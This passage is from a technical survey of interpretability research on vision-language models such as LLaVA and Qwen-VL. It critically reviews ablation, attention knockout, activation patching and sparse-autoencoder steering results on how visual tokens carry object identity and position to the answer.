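Much of this loss comes from how Zhang and colleagues selected questions. They kept only those that a model answered correctly with the full video and incorrectly with the object masked. The object was therefore certain to matter to the answer, and the ablation could only test whether the object's information was still in its own tokens after encoding.

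The video-trained LLaVA-OneVision still answered 60.8% of the open questions correctly without the object's tokens, and 51.7% when two rings of surrounding tokens were removed as well. Since the model had failed when the object itself was masked, information about the object must have reached the model through tokens further away, unless the object's tokens survived in some frames. The image-trained version lost about 15 points whether Zhang and colleagues replaced 100 random tokens or 900, so a loss of that size is weak evidence of which tokens matter.

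Zhang and colleagues then replaced every object token with the language model's vector for the object's name, such as "towel". In the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy recovered from 17.3% to 82.9%, and a wrong name made the answers worse. They conclude that reasoning relies on concepts in a form aligned with language. But in open questions such as "Which object ...?", the inserted word is the answer, so the model may only have to copy it. The experiment shows that the language model can use a word's vector at a visual position, but not that ordinary visual tokens resemble word vectors.

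### Tokens that no others can replace

Ablating a whole object can't show whether all of its tokens matter. In LLaVA, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, estimated a contribution for every visual token. They asked for the main object in COCO images, ablated many different subsets of tokens and fitted a linear model to the correct word's logit, scaled to run from 0 with everything ablated to 1 with nothing ablated:

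$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^\top \theta + b$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if token $j$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and $\theta_j$ is the token's estimated contribution. Most of the important tokens lay on the object, which agrees with Neo and colleagues' findings. But only a few of the object's tokens had large coefficients, and some background tokens had them too.

The coefficients don't measure how much information a token holds. Suppose $k$ tokens each contain the object's name, any one of them is enough for the answer, and each stays intact with probability $p$. Token $j$ then makes a difference only when all the others are missing, so

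$$\theta_j = (1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $p = 0.5$, two such tokens get a coefficient of 0.5 each, but ten get 0.002 each and would look blank on a map of the image. The sparse maps may therefore show which tokens are hard to replace. This would also fit the small effect of removing an object's interior.

The background tokens are harder to interpret because the evidence for them is a set of example images from LLaVA models. Kim and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores information about the whole image in tokens away from the main object, or that the language model stores information in background tokens. High-norm tokens are the usual candidates for where the encoder stores this information, but replacing them did no harm in the experiments above, which counts against that version of the first explanation.

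Attention predicted the coefficients only moderately well. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation between them was 0.70, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and many tokens that received a lot of attention contributed little.

### Sinks, dead tokens and pruning

Some visual tokens receive high attention whatever word the model is processing. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, identified them by extreme values in a few fixed dimensions of the hidden state, the same dimensions that are extreme in the marker at the beginning of a text. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, their measure is

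$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i^2}}$$

where $D$ is the length of the vector. A token with a value of 20 or more counts as a visual sink. Removing these tokens did not significantly affect the answers, even though they drew much of the attention.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, divided all the visual tokens that enter the language model into sink, dead and alive tokens. Sink tokens include those just described and the high-norm tokens from the encoder. Dead tokens, about 30% of the total, are nearly the same in every image, lie far from word vectors and receive little attention. Alive tokens, about 60%, carry content specific to the image.

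Fan and colleagues tested these roles by deleting tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B's input. Deleting the sinks barely changed the average score over four groups of benchmarks, from 52.7 to 52.8. Deleting the dead tokens raised it to 53.7, and nearly all of that gain came from tests that require the model to locate an object from a description, where the score rose from 54.0 to 57.7. Deleting the same number of other tokens at random lowered the average to 50.1.

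They also report that the average sink vectors of different images have a cosine similarity above 0.99, and infer that these tokens contain no information about the particular image. The similarity alone can't establish this, since at 0.99 a vector can have a component perpendicular to the other that is 14% of its length. The deletion test is better evidence, and it agrees with Schaumlöffel and colleagues' results for long vectors.

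Even among the tokens on an object, few have vectors close to its name. Fan and colleagues looked up the five words closest to each visual token. At the input, these included the object's label for only about 2% of the tokens inside its bounding box, and this rose to about 10% after the seventh layer. These figures are a lower bound on how many tokens carry the object's identity, because a later layer can use a direction that isn't close to any word. In a small test of how much one token can hold, Fan and colleagues drew single objects small enough to fit into one patch. The model recognised only six, but for five of those it also gave the correct colour and number.

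When many visual tokens are removed, a token's role is a poor guide to whether the model needs it. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods that discard visual tokens to save computation, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and ten benchmarks. DivPrune, which keeps a varied selection, discarded more of the sink and dead tokens than the other two. It scored best on several benchmarks, but FastV, which often keeps sinks because it ranks tokens by attention, scored best on others. Exempting dead tokens from removal sometimes improved the results.

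They also found that the simple procedure of assigning roles by matching each token to its nearest word labels many sinks as alive, so they instead compared tokens with the average vector of each group. Each dead token receives little attention, but as a group they receive a noticeable amount, so discarding them all redistributes attention among the remaining tokens. The deletions that Fan and colleagues report as harmless were made from otherwise complete images, and the same tokens may matter when most of the alive ones are missing.

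### Where the order of objects is stored

The experiments so far mostly concern what an object is or where its edges lie. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied relations between objects. Their simplest images show three coloured squares in a row, and the model has to name the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one.

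Linear probes trained on the squares' post-connector tokens identified the left, middle and right squares almost perfectly. When Cui and colleagues applied the same probes to background tokens, the probes also labelled the tokens above and below the left square "left", and gave those around the other squares the matching labels. The labels formed vertical strips across the image.

To test whether the language model uses this information, they swapped the position information while keeping the colours in place. Suppose the base image has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the source image has the reverse. They copied the source's right strip, which contains the red square, into the left side of the base image, and the source's left strip, which contains the blue one, into the right side. Red is still on the left of the sequence, but its vectors come from the right side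 of the source image. When asked for the colour of the left square, a model that uses token order will answer "red", while one that reads position from the vectors' content will answer "blue".

In Qwen2-VL-7B, exchanging the strips at the language model's input changed the answer to "blue". Exchanging only the squares' own tokens did not do so reliably. The probes could decode a square's position from its own tokens, but those tokens were not enough to determine the answer when the background conflicted with them.

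The two patches also differ in size. Of the image's 144 tokens, the two squares cover eight, four each, while the two full-height strips, each four tokens wide, cover 96. The strips may have the larger effect because background tokens are especially important for order or because there are so many of them. Patching the background strips without the squares would help separate these explanations.

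Why the background contains this information depends on the encoder. Gemma 3's encoder adds a learned vector for each grid position to the patches before its first layer. A probe trained at that point already gave background tokens in a square's column a 90% probability of the matching label. These tokens can't yet contain anything about the squares, because no attention has occurred, so the probe must be using their column position. Qwen2-VL's encoder supplies position only within attention, and its probe was at chance at the start and perfect by layer 10.

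Later encoder layers represent order as well as location. Cui and colleagues shifted the row of squares so that the same spot held the rightmost square in one image and the leftmost in another. A probe trained on both layouts learned to tell the two cases apart. When they patched between such layouts, the model gave substantial probability to both the answer based on location and the answer based on order.

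### What the language model can restore

Cui and colleagues then removed the encoder's information about order. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100 to 60% on the coloured squares and to 43% on images of everyday objects, where chance is 33%.

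With this information gone, swapping just the squares' tokens did change the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20 of the language model. The language model had therefore built its own representation of the squares' order and stored it in their tokens. Cui and colleagues regard this as a backup for the encoder's signal.

The size of the encoder's contribution is less certain because the replacement falsifies position information rather than simply removing it. All three squares now have vectors from the middle of an image, which may mislead the language model. In the smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, accuracy on everyday objects fell to 19%, well below chance, which misleading information would explain better than missing information.

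Two of the five models behaved differently. In Qwen3-VL-8B, patching the visual tokens had no effect at the input but did have one from the first layer of the language model onward, as expected, since the model adds further image features in its early layers. In Pixtral-12B, exchanging strips worked only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which its language model builds its own order. Pixtral seems to take little information about order from its encoder. Even without intervention, it answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

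For photographs, Cui and colleagues added the probes' directions to the visual tokens:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + \alpha_i w_i$$

Here $e_t$ is visual token $t$, $w_i$ is the probe's vector for position $i$, and $\alpha_i$ sets the strength. On COCO images with questions about left and right or above and below, this intervention corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40.2% of Gemma's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions. These figures use whichever strength worked best for each image. When the researchers chose one strength on some errors and tested it on others, it corrected 32 to 38% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 22 to 29% of Gemma's. It corrected 9 of Gemma's 41 left–right errors, compared with 7 for a random direction.

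Cui and colleagues describe this as amplifying the encoder's information about order. But the formula adds the same vector to every token, so the difference between a token on the left and one on the right does not change. The correction may come from some other effect on the language model, and it supports their account less directly than the exchange of strips does.

### Why some results look local and others spread out

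Studies disagree partly because researchers draw the object's border in different places. When the object's tokens were replaced, LLaVA-7B still named 19.4% of the objects, and replacing one more ring of about 35 tokens reduced this to 11.3%. Replacing 276 random tokens in an otherwise intact image caused a drop of only 3.3 points, so the tokens next to an object contain something about it. Selecting only the patches that lie wholly inside the object leaves more of this information in place than selecting every patch the object touches, so the same model will seem to store the object less locally.

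Encoders also differ in how far they spread an object's information. Removing two extra rings of tokens lowered LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on videos from 17.3 to 7.4%, while LLaVA-OneVision still answered half of the questions without them. Models also treat position differently. Schaumlöffel and colleagues' position classifiers recovered little of a token's exact row and column from the last layers of the encoders in LLaVA and InternVL, and the connector's output preserved this information mainly at the four corners. The language model rebuilt it, most accurately around layers 12 and 13 in LLaVA and layer 7 in InternVL. Distinguishing left, middle and right is much easier than identifying one of 24 columns, but the interventions also suggest that the models really do differ. In LLaVA, scrambling the sequence of visual tokens ruined the bounding boxes even though every vector kept its content,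 so the model must rely on the order of the tokens. Qwen2-VL followed the content of the vectors when it conflicted with their order.

Which tokens matter depends mostly on the task. A model can name an object from a few of its tokens in any order, so experiments on naming find a small, local and partly redundant set. To give a bounding box, the model needs the object's tokens to be in the right places relative to the rest of the sequence. When Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that visual tokens could not exchange information inside the language model, its score on locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2, while its score on general questions stayed at 58.7. Even colour is less local than it seems. In their images of single small patches, the model often gave the background's colour when it differed from the object's, so the tokens that suffice to name a bus may not determine what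 colour the model says it is.

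## By what route does visual information reach the answer?

When someone asks a model what colour a bus is, the visual tokens over the bus may hold the colour, but the model computes its answer at the last position of the prompt. The colour information can reach that position by two obvious routes. On the direct route, the last position attends to the visual tokens. On the text-mediated route, the question's tokens, such as "bus", attend to the visual tokens in an earlier layer, and the last position then attends to the question's tokens. A model can use both routes for the same answer.

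### Knockouts that seemed to disagree

Neo and colleagues tested the direct route in LLaVA-1.5 with attention knockout. They took 100 images with questions such as "What is on the bed?", began the reply with "It is a", and blocked the last position from attending to the object's tokens and the ring of tokens around them. Blocking layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of the original, and blocking all layers reduced it to 67%. They concluded that the model extracts object information directly from the visual tokens in the middle to late layers. But the model kept two thirds of its performance with all layers blocked, so the object's identity must also have reached the last position through the text or from visual tokens further from the object.

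They also tested a suggestion from earlier work that the model first summarises the image in the last row of visual tokens. Blocking that row from attending to the rest of the image had no effect.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion about the direct route. They used six types of question from GQA, with about 920 image–question pairs per type, and blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time. If $p_1$ is the probability of the model's answer before the block and $p_2$ its probability afterwards, their score is

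$$p_c = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100$$

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the last position from attending to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% for one question type, while blocking it from attending to the image had almost no effect. Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered the probability by about 60% on average in the earliest layers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the question's tokens take in information from the image and pass it to the last position. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel reported a similar result for captioning in *What's in the Image?* (2024). Descriptions failed completely when the prompt's tokens could not attend to the image, but remained partly correct when only the generated words were blocked from attending to it.

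These results conflict less than they seem to. LLaVA-1.5-13B has 40 layers, so when attention is blocked in nine of them, the last position can still attend to the image in the other 31. A small effect in every window therefore doesn't rule out the direct route. The questions also differed, with Neo and colleagues asking for the name of an object and Zhang and colleagues asking about attributes, relations and comparisons.

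### Patching between matched images

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the matter by patching between pairs of images. They compared three tasks:

- recognition, such as "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
- relations, such as "Where is the circle in relation to the square?"
- localization, such as "Where is the circle in the image?"

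For each task, they drew 400 synthetic images with a coloured shape at the top, bottom, left or right of a white background. The images for relations have a second shape in the centre. The two images in a pair differ only in the kind of shape or only in its position. They also used natural images, mostly photographs. For relations and localization, they paired each image with its mirror image. For recognition, they paired different photographs that suit the same question, usually "What is the person holding?". They kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images.

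The main test patches the activations of all question tokens, in every layer, from the source run into the base run. The visual tokens then represent the base image while the question tokens carry any information they received from the source image, and the answer shows which has more influence. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Task | Images | Pairs | Answer follows the visual tokens | Answer follows the question's tokens |
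|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Recognition | Natural | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Relations | Synthetic | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Relations | Natural | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localization | Synthetic | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Localization | Natural | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Patching one layer at a time shows in which layers the information moves. For relations, patching restores the source answer when applied to the visual tokens in early layers, the question's tokens in middle layers, and the last position in late layers. Patching the question's tokens restores nothing in any layer for recognition, but it restores almost the whole effect in the middle layers for localization in natural images.

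The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL followed the same pattern. The 8-billion version departed from it most, with only 79.5% of answers about synthetic relations following the question's tokens. InternVL3.5-4B also showed the pattern, but with weaker restoration. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, localization was text-mediated for synthetic images too. LLaVA's results for synthetic relations are weak evidence, because it answered only 28.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 24.8% without an image.

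Salazar and colleagues suggest that localization switches routes because photographs contain distractors. A synthetic localization image contains only one shape, so the model can report its position without using the shape's name. In a photograph, the model has to use the name to pick out one object among several, and the name's tokens are a natural place to gather that object's position. Relations also fit this account, since those images always contain at least two objects.

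Recognition in photographs fits less easily, because "What is the person holding?" also picks out one object among several, yet 59 of the 61 answers followed the visual tokens. The type of answer may matter too. Qwen3-VL's results are consistent with a narrower rule, that the text-mediated route dominates when the answer is a position and the question has to single out an object. But this rule comes from the same six results it explains, and LLaVA's results on synthetic localization already contradict it. Adding a second shape to the synthetic localization images would be a simple way to test it.

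### When the prompt lists the possible answers

The wording of the prompt can also change the route. When Salazar and colleagues added an instruction to answer only with one of the listed shapes, accuracy on synthetic recognition stayed at 100%. But patching the question's tokens in the middle layers, which had restored none of the effect before, now restored a substantial part of it. Listing the answers did not switch the route for relations or localization, and paraphrasing the question without listing the answers left the dominant route unchanged in all three tasks.

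A likely reason is that the list provides positions where the model can compare each option with the image, which an open question lacks. If "circle" appears in the prompt, its position can attend to the image and record whether the word matches, and the last position then only has to find the match.

This helps explain what Zhang and colleagues found. Three of their six question types list the possible answers, as in "Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door?". They saw direct flow from the image for only one type, and it was slight. That type asks an open question about an attribute, such as "In which part of the image is the dog?".

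Stronger evidence comes from video. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B a video and two Italian sentences that differed in one detail, and asked for the correct description. They used 1,600 sentence pairs each for spatial, causal and temporal details. They blocked one part of the text at a time from attending to the video, in all layers, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two complete sentences as its response.

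Blocking the response's tokens from accessing the video reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Blocking the whole user prompt, which includes both options, from accessing the video reduced accuracy by 11 to 16 points on spatial and causal items. The models scored 13 to 19 points lower with the text alone than with the video, so this block removed roughly 80 to 90% of the video's contribution, even though the response's tokens could still access the video directly. Most of the loss in accuracy came from blocking the options. Blocking only the instruction, "Choose the correct description", changed accuracy on these items by less than one point.

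Testa and colleagues also blocked particular kinds of words within the options from accessing the video. Blocking nouns consistently had among the largest effects, and blocking verbs mattered more for temporal items than for the others.

The temporal results are hard to interpret because the two models scored 43% and 44%, below the 50% expected by chance. When they answered with the letter of the option instead, they scored 77% and 73%. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from comparing the probabilities of whole sentences. In the 523 items whose sentences depended on the word "while", the models preferred the correct sentence only 13% and 17% of the time. A block that changes such a score may be changing the model's preference for certain wordings as much as its use of the video.

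### A route the model can fall back on

Qwen3-VL's answers about shapes follow the visual tokens, but its question tokens also contain information about the shape. Salazar and colleagues tested the model with a noise image, so that only the patched question tokens carried information about the original image. The model named every synthetic shape correctly and recovered 81.9% of its correct answers on natural recognition, 94.9% on relations and 95.8% on localization. Using a black image instead of noise raised the natural recognition figure to 91.7%, so the noise caused part of the shortfall.

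They also blocked each connection in all layers. The table gives the change in Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Images | Last position cannot read the image | Question cannot read the image | Last position cannot read the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Natural | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations | Synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
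| Relations | Natural | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | Natural | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Blocking the direct route from the visual tokens to the answer never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points, even for recognition, where patching had shown that the answer follows the visual tokens. Salazar and colleagues infer that the model reroutes the information through the question's tokens. For localization in photographs, blocking the direct route slightly improved accuracy, and they suggest that this route sometimes adds a misleading signal.

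In the last column, accuracy on synthetic relations stayed at 100% even when the last position could not attend to any of the question's tokens in any layer. The model needs the question to answer where the circle is in relation to the square, so the question must have reached the last position through positions outside the three groups. The obvious candidates are the template tokens, fixed markers such as those that open the model's turn. Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked these tokens, and they acknowledge that visual information could pass through them.

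Kim and colleagues found direct evidence for such a third route in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked the model to name the main object in an image and blocked individual text tokens from receiving image information. Blocking the final colon and pieces of the label "ASSISTANT" just before it caused the largest losses. Letting only those few tokens receive image information preserved 97.7% of the correct word's logit. The words of the question received almost no image information, although they specify what the model has to look for. Kim and colleagues suggest that the question's meaning first moves to the label and the colon, which then collect the matching information from the image.

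This agrees with Salazar and colleagues that the question's words do not normally carry an object's identity when the prompt is open. It also means their "direct" route may partly run through the template. However, Kim and colleagues first reduced the model to a small set of attention heads that was enough to produce the answer. This could have removed heads that bring image information to the question's words as a backup.

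### What the model uses, what it needs and what would suffice

Patching, knockout and noise gave different results for the same task because they measure different things. Suppose a model has to name a shape, and its score is the logit of "circle" minus the logit of "square". The visual tokens directly contribute 5 in favour of the shape they show. The question's tokens contribute 2 in favour of the shape they have received information about.

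| Run | Direct route | Text-mediated route | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a circle | +5 | +2 | +7 | Circle |
| Image of a square | −5 | −2 | −7 | Square |
| Image of a square, question's tokens from the circle run | −5 | +2 | −3 | Square |
| Noise image, question's tokens from the circle run | 0 | +2 | +2 | Circle |
| Image of a circle, direct route blocked | 0 | +2 | +2 | Circle |
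| Image of a circle, text-mediated route blocked | +5 | 0 | +5 | Circle |

Patching between matched images measures how much the example model uses each route. The two routes then carry conflicting information, and the answer follows the direct route, which contributes most of the score. Knockout tests whether either route is necessary, and neither is, since blocking either one alone leaves the answer unchanged. Patching into a noise image tests whether a route is sufficient. With no conflicting information from the image, patching the question's tokens produces the correct answer, so the text-mediated route is sufficient.

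A route can't be necessary if the other one is sufficient, so a knockout with no effect is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the blocked connection. The damage that Neo and colleagues found, however, shows that LLaVA had no adequate substitute for the direct route for some questions.

The example also shows that the measures Salazar and colleagues used for recognition, probabilities and answers, can understate the contribution of the question's tokens. Patching those tokens moves the logit difference from −7 to −3, which is 4 of the 14 points between the two intact runs, a restoration of 0.29. If only two words are possible, the probability of "circle" rises from 0.1% to 4.7%, a restoration of 0.05. The answer doesn't change, so counting answers gives a restoration of zero. The paper claims that recognition in Qwen3-VL relies entirely on the direct route, but its results establish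 only that this route dominates. Measuring the logit difference would show whether the question's tokens also contribute.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, patching and knockout support opposite conclusions about the route. Salazar and colleagues report that shape recognition follows the direct route in this model too, because patching the question's tokens does not transfer the answer. But blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image reduced accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same score as without an image. Blocking the last position from attending to the image reduced accuracy by only half a point.

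One possible explanation is that patching transfers only what differs between the two images. If the question's tokens receive information that both images share, such as the presence of a single outlined shape, patching leaves it unchanged. Knockout removes it, and later steps may depend on it. Another explanation is that blocking the connection disrupts the question's tokens by forcing their attention elsewhere. Replacing what they receive from the image with an average over many images, as Kim and colleagues did for attention heads, would help separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, the knockout shows that LLaVA needs the connection, but not that the connection carries the shape's name.

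### In which layers the text takes in the image

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) located the layers where visual information passes to the text positions. The researchers blocked all text positions from the image, either in windows of five layers or in a growing range that starts at the first layer. In a second experiment, they also skipped the visual tokens' own processing by copying their hidden states unchanged past the affected layers. They measured average performance on six benchmarks, scaled so that 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model without image information.

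LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B kept more than 90% of their performance when the image was removed from the first six layers. Removing it from a window of layers did the most damage around layers 8, 16 and 12 respectively, and removing it from the last layers had no effect. In LLaVA-OneVision, blocking attention from text to image in layers 6 to 12 did little harm, but skipping the processing of the visual tokens there did serious damage. These layers seem to prepare the visual tokens before their information moves to the text tokens.

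This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found their largest effect in the earliest layers. Part of the difference comes from the method. A nine-layer window centred on layer 4 extends to layer 8, and a 60% fall in probability can leave the answer unchanged. The models also differ, and Zhang and colleagues report less early transfer from the rest of the image in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA than in the 13-billion-parameter version.

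They found a second, smaller drop around layer 10, of about 21% for four of the six question types. When they separated the patches showing the objects in the question from the rest, the other patches accounted for most of the early drop and the object patches for most of the later one. They conclude that general information about the image reaches the question's tokens first, followed by the details relevant to the question. The layers of the later stage closely match those that Palacios and colleagues identified. The early stage is less certain because the other patches usually cover most of the image, so blocking them redistributes a lot of attention, which may cause some of the drop.

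The answer starts to appear at the last position by the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues applied the language head to the hidden states there and found that the answer's probability rose from almost zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. At this stage the word begins with a lower-case letter, and in later layers it is replaced by the capitalised form that the model writes.

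Palacios and colleagues then examined visual instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a language model to follow instructions about images. Training only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, along with the connector, gave 98.9% of the fully trained model's average performance. Training all the other layers instead gave 93.7%. For LLaVA-OneVision, training layers 8 to 25 gave 100.4% and training the rest gave 98.0%.

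This suggests that the middle layers are important, more clearly in LLaVA than in LLaVA-OneVision. But it shows which layers' weights training has to change, and visual information may travel through other layers, since untrained layers still process it. The knockouts don't distinguish the routes either, because they block the question's tokens and the last position together. They show when visual information reaches the text but not which part of the text it reaches.

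### Which attention heads carry it

Schaumlöffel and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, using 50 images with and without the object. In LLaVA, most of the heads with mediation fractions clearly different from zero were in layers 11 to 16, both for recognising objects and for giving their bounding boxes. In InternVL-3.5-8B, they were in layers 16 to 22. Nearly all heads outside these ranges had fractions close to zero.

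The two tasks shared few of their most important heads. Of the ten with the highest fractions for each task, two were the same in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Among the top 50, the overlap was 20 heads in LLaVA-7B, 15 in LLaVA-13B and 18 in InternVL. This is more than chance would produce, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the sets as largely distinct. Two random sets of 50 from LLaVA-7B's 1,024 heads would share about $50 \times 50 / 1024 \approx 2.4$. Even if both sets came only from the 192 heads in layers 11 to 16, they would share about 13.

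To check whether the model needs these heads, Schaumlöffel and colleagues ranked them by mediation fraction and set the outputs of more and more of them to zero. Removing the heads with high fractions for bounding boxes damaged the boxes far more than removing the same number of heads with fractions near zero. Removing the heads that mattered for recognition also damaged the boxes badly, so the team infers that the model first identifies an object and then locates it.

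That order is plausible, since the model has to find the named object before drawing a box around it. But the shared heads could explain part of the damage, and the team measured only the accuracy of the boxes. The case for a sequence would be stronger if removing the bounding-box heads left recognition intact. Setting a head to zero also removes everything else it does, including any processing of the text.

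Kim and colleagues found a much less concentrated process. Using 200 COCO images with one main object, they replaced only the image information that each head passes to the text with an average. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the correct word's logit. They therefore removed many different sets of heads and fitted a linear model to the results, as they did for visual tokens. On average across ten models, the linear fit explained more than 77% of the variation in the logit.

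They next measured how many heads are enough to produce the answer and how many must be removed to prevent it. Starting with all heads ablated, they restored them in order of estimated contribution until the logit reached 80% of its normal value. Then, starting from the intact model, they removed heads in the same order until the logit fell below 20%. They had to remove considerably more heads in the second test than they had restored in the first, and the difference was greater in larger models. Many heads therefore seem to carry the same information.

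This redundancy can reconcile the two studies. Suppose three heads each detect the object and any one is enough for the model to answer "yes". Patching one head into a run without the object restores the whole effect, so each gets a mediation fraction of 1. Removing one from the intact model changes nothing, because the other two remain. High fractions for a few heads are compatible with small losses when researchers remove heads one at a time. But high fractions don't support Schaumlöffel and colleagues' description of the pathways as having little redundancy. Testing that description would require patching the top heads together and comparing the joint effect with the sum of their separate effects.

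Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much a head contributes to naming the object and how strongly it attends to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attend strongly to the image but contribute little to the object's name. The image's content was a better predictor of which heads contributed. Similar heads tended to contribute for pictures of the same kind of object, even when the object's size and position differed. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the pattern stayed much the same across nine rewordings of the question and across photographs, sketches and clip art.

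## Can single features of the encoder's output be credited with words?

A visual token over a pencil may encode the pencil's identity, its colour and something about the desk behind it. Replacing the whole token changes all of these together, so the result can't show which of them caused the word "pencil" to appear in a caption. A finer experiment uses a single direction in the token's vector space as the mediator and changes the token only along that direction. The right direction is hard to find. The vector's dimensions, usually called neurons, are poor candidates because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as cellphones and rulers.

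### A dictionary of directions

Sparse autoencoders learn candidate directions from unlabelled activations. In the simplest version, which Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, set out, the network turns a vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$ and rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

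Training minimises

$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, so most of them are zero for any given input. Column $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_k$, is the direction for feature $k$. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the largest feature values.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained such dictionaries on CLIP, the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5. The one they used to change LLaVA's text has 65,536 features, 64 for each of the encoder's 1,024 dimensions. A feature gets its name from the images that activate it most, so the name is reliable only to the extent that those images are alike. Pach and colleagues score this by averaging the similarity between pairs of images, weighting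 each pair by how strongly both images activate the feature. People who compared the top images of two features agreed with the score 79% of the time about which set looked more uniform. This supports the names as descriptions of what activates a feature, but it doesn't show how the feature affects the text.

### Editing one feature and nothing else

To edit a feature in LLaVA, the researcher inserts the autoencoder between the vision encoder and the connector, computes $z$ for each visual token and changes the chosen value to get $z'$. The simplest procedure then passes $\mathrm{decode}(z')$ to the connector. But decoding only approximates the vision encoder's output, so the connector receives a different vector even if $z' = z$. In one of Pach and colleagues' setups, with 20 active features, the reconstruction explained 67% of the variance.

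A better edit adds only the difference between the two decoded vectors:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{decode}(z') - \mathrm{decode}(z)$$

If $\varepsilon = h - \mathrm{decode}(z)$ is the reconstruction error, then $h' = \mathrm{decode}(z') + \varepsilon$. The same error is present before and after the edit, so it cannot account for a change in the text. When only feature $k$ changes, the formula reduces to a step along one direction:

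$$h' = h + (z'_k - z_k)\, d_k$$

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of replacing CLIP's image vector with a reconstruction for image classification, using three datasets and two encoders. Accuracy fell in 15 of the 18 cases, by up to 26 percentage points. Adding a decoded difference that amplified the active features to the original vector instead raised accuracy in all six combinations of dataset and encoder, by 0.9 to 4.1 points. They also prove that amplifying every active feature brings the reconstruction error back in proportion to the amplification. Editing a single feature avoids this.

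Keeping the error has a drawback too. Whatever the dictionary failed to capture about the pencil stays in $\varepsilon$, so the model may still write "pencil" after the pencil feature is set to zero. A feature edit that changes the text is therefore more informative than one that doesn't.

### Words for things that are not in the image

Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a white image and asked for a short love poem. They then set a feature for pencils to the same value in every visual token. As they raised the value, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually became entirely about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. When they lowered the value of the knife feature, LLaVA first described the knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still describing the board and the strawberries.

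In a larger test, they set one feature at a time to 100 and asked LLaVA what the image showed, in exactly one word. They then measured the similarity, in CLIP's embedding space, between LLaVA's word and the 16 images that most activate that feature.

| Input | Features tested | Similarity without steering | Similarity with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| White image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet images | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

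For comparison, images paired with their correct class names average 0.283, and random pairs average 0.185. The gain is about half of this range. Pach and colleagues describe it as about 22% of the range, but 22% is the gain relative to the unsteered score on the white image. The averages don't show how often LLaVA named the concept, because a moderate rise in every case and a large rise in some cases can give the same mean.

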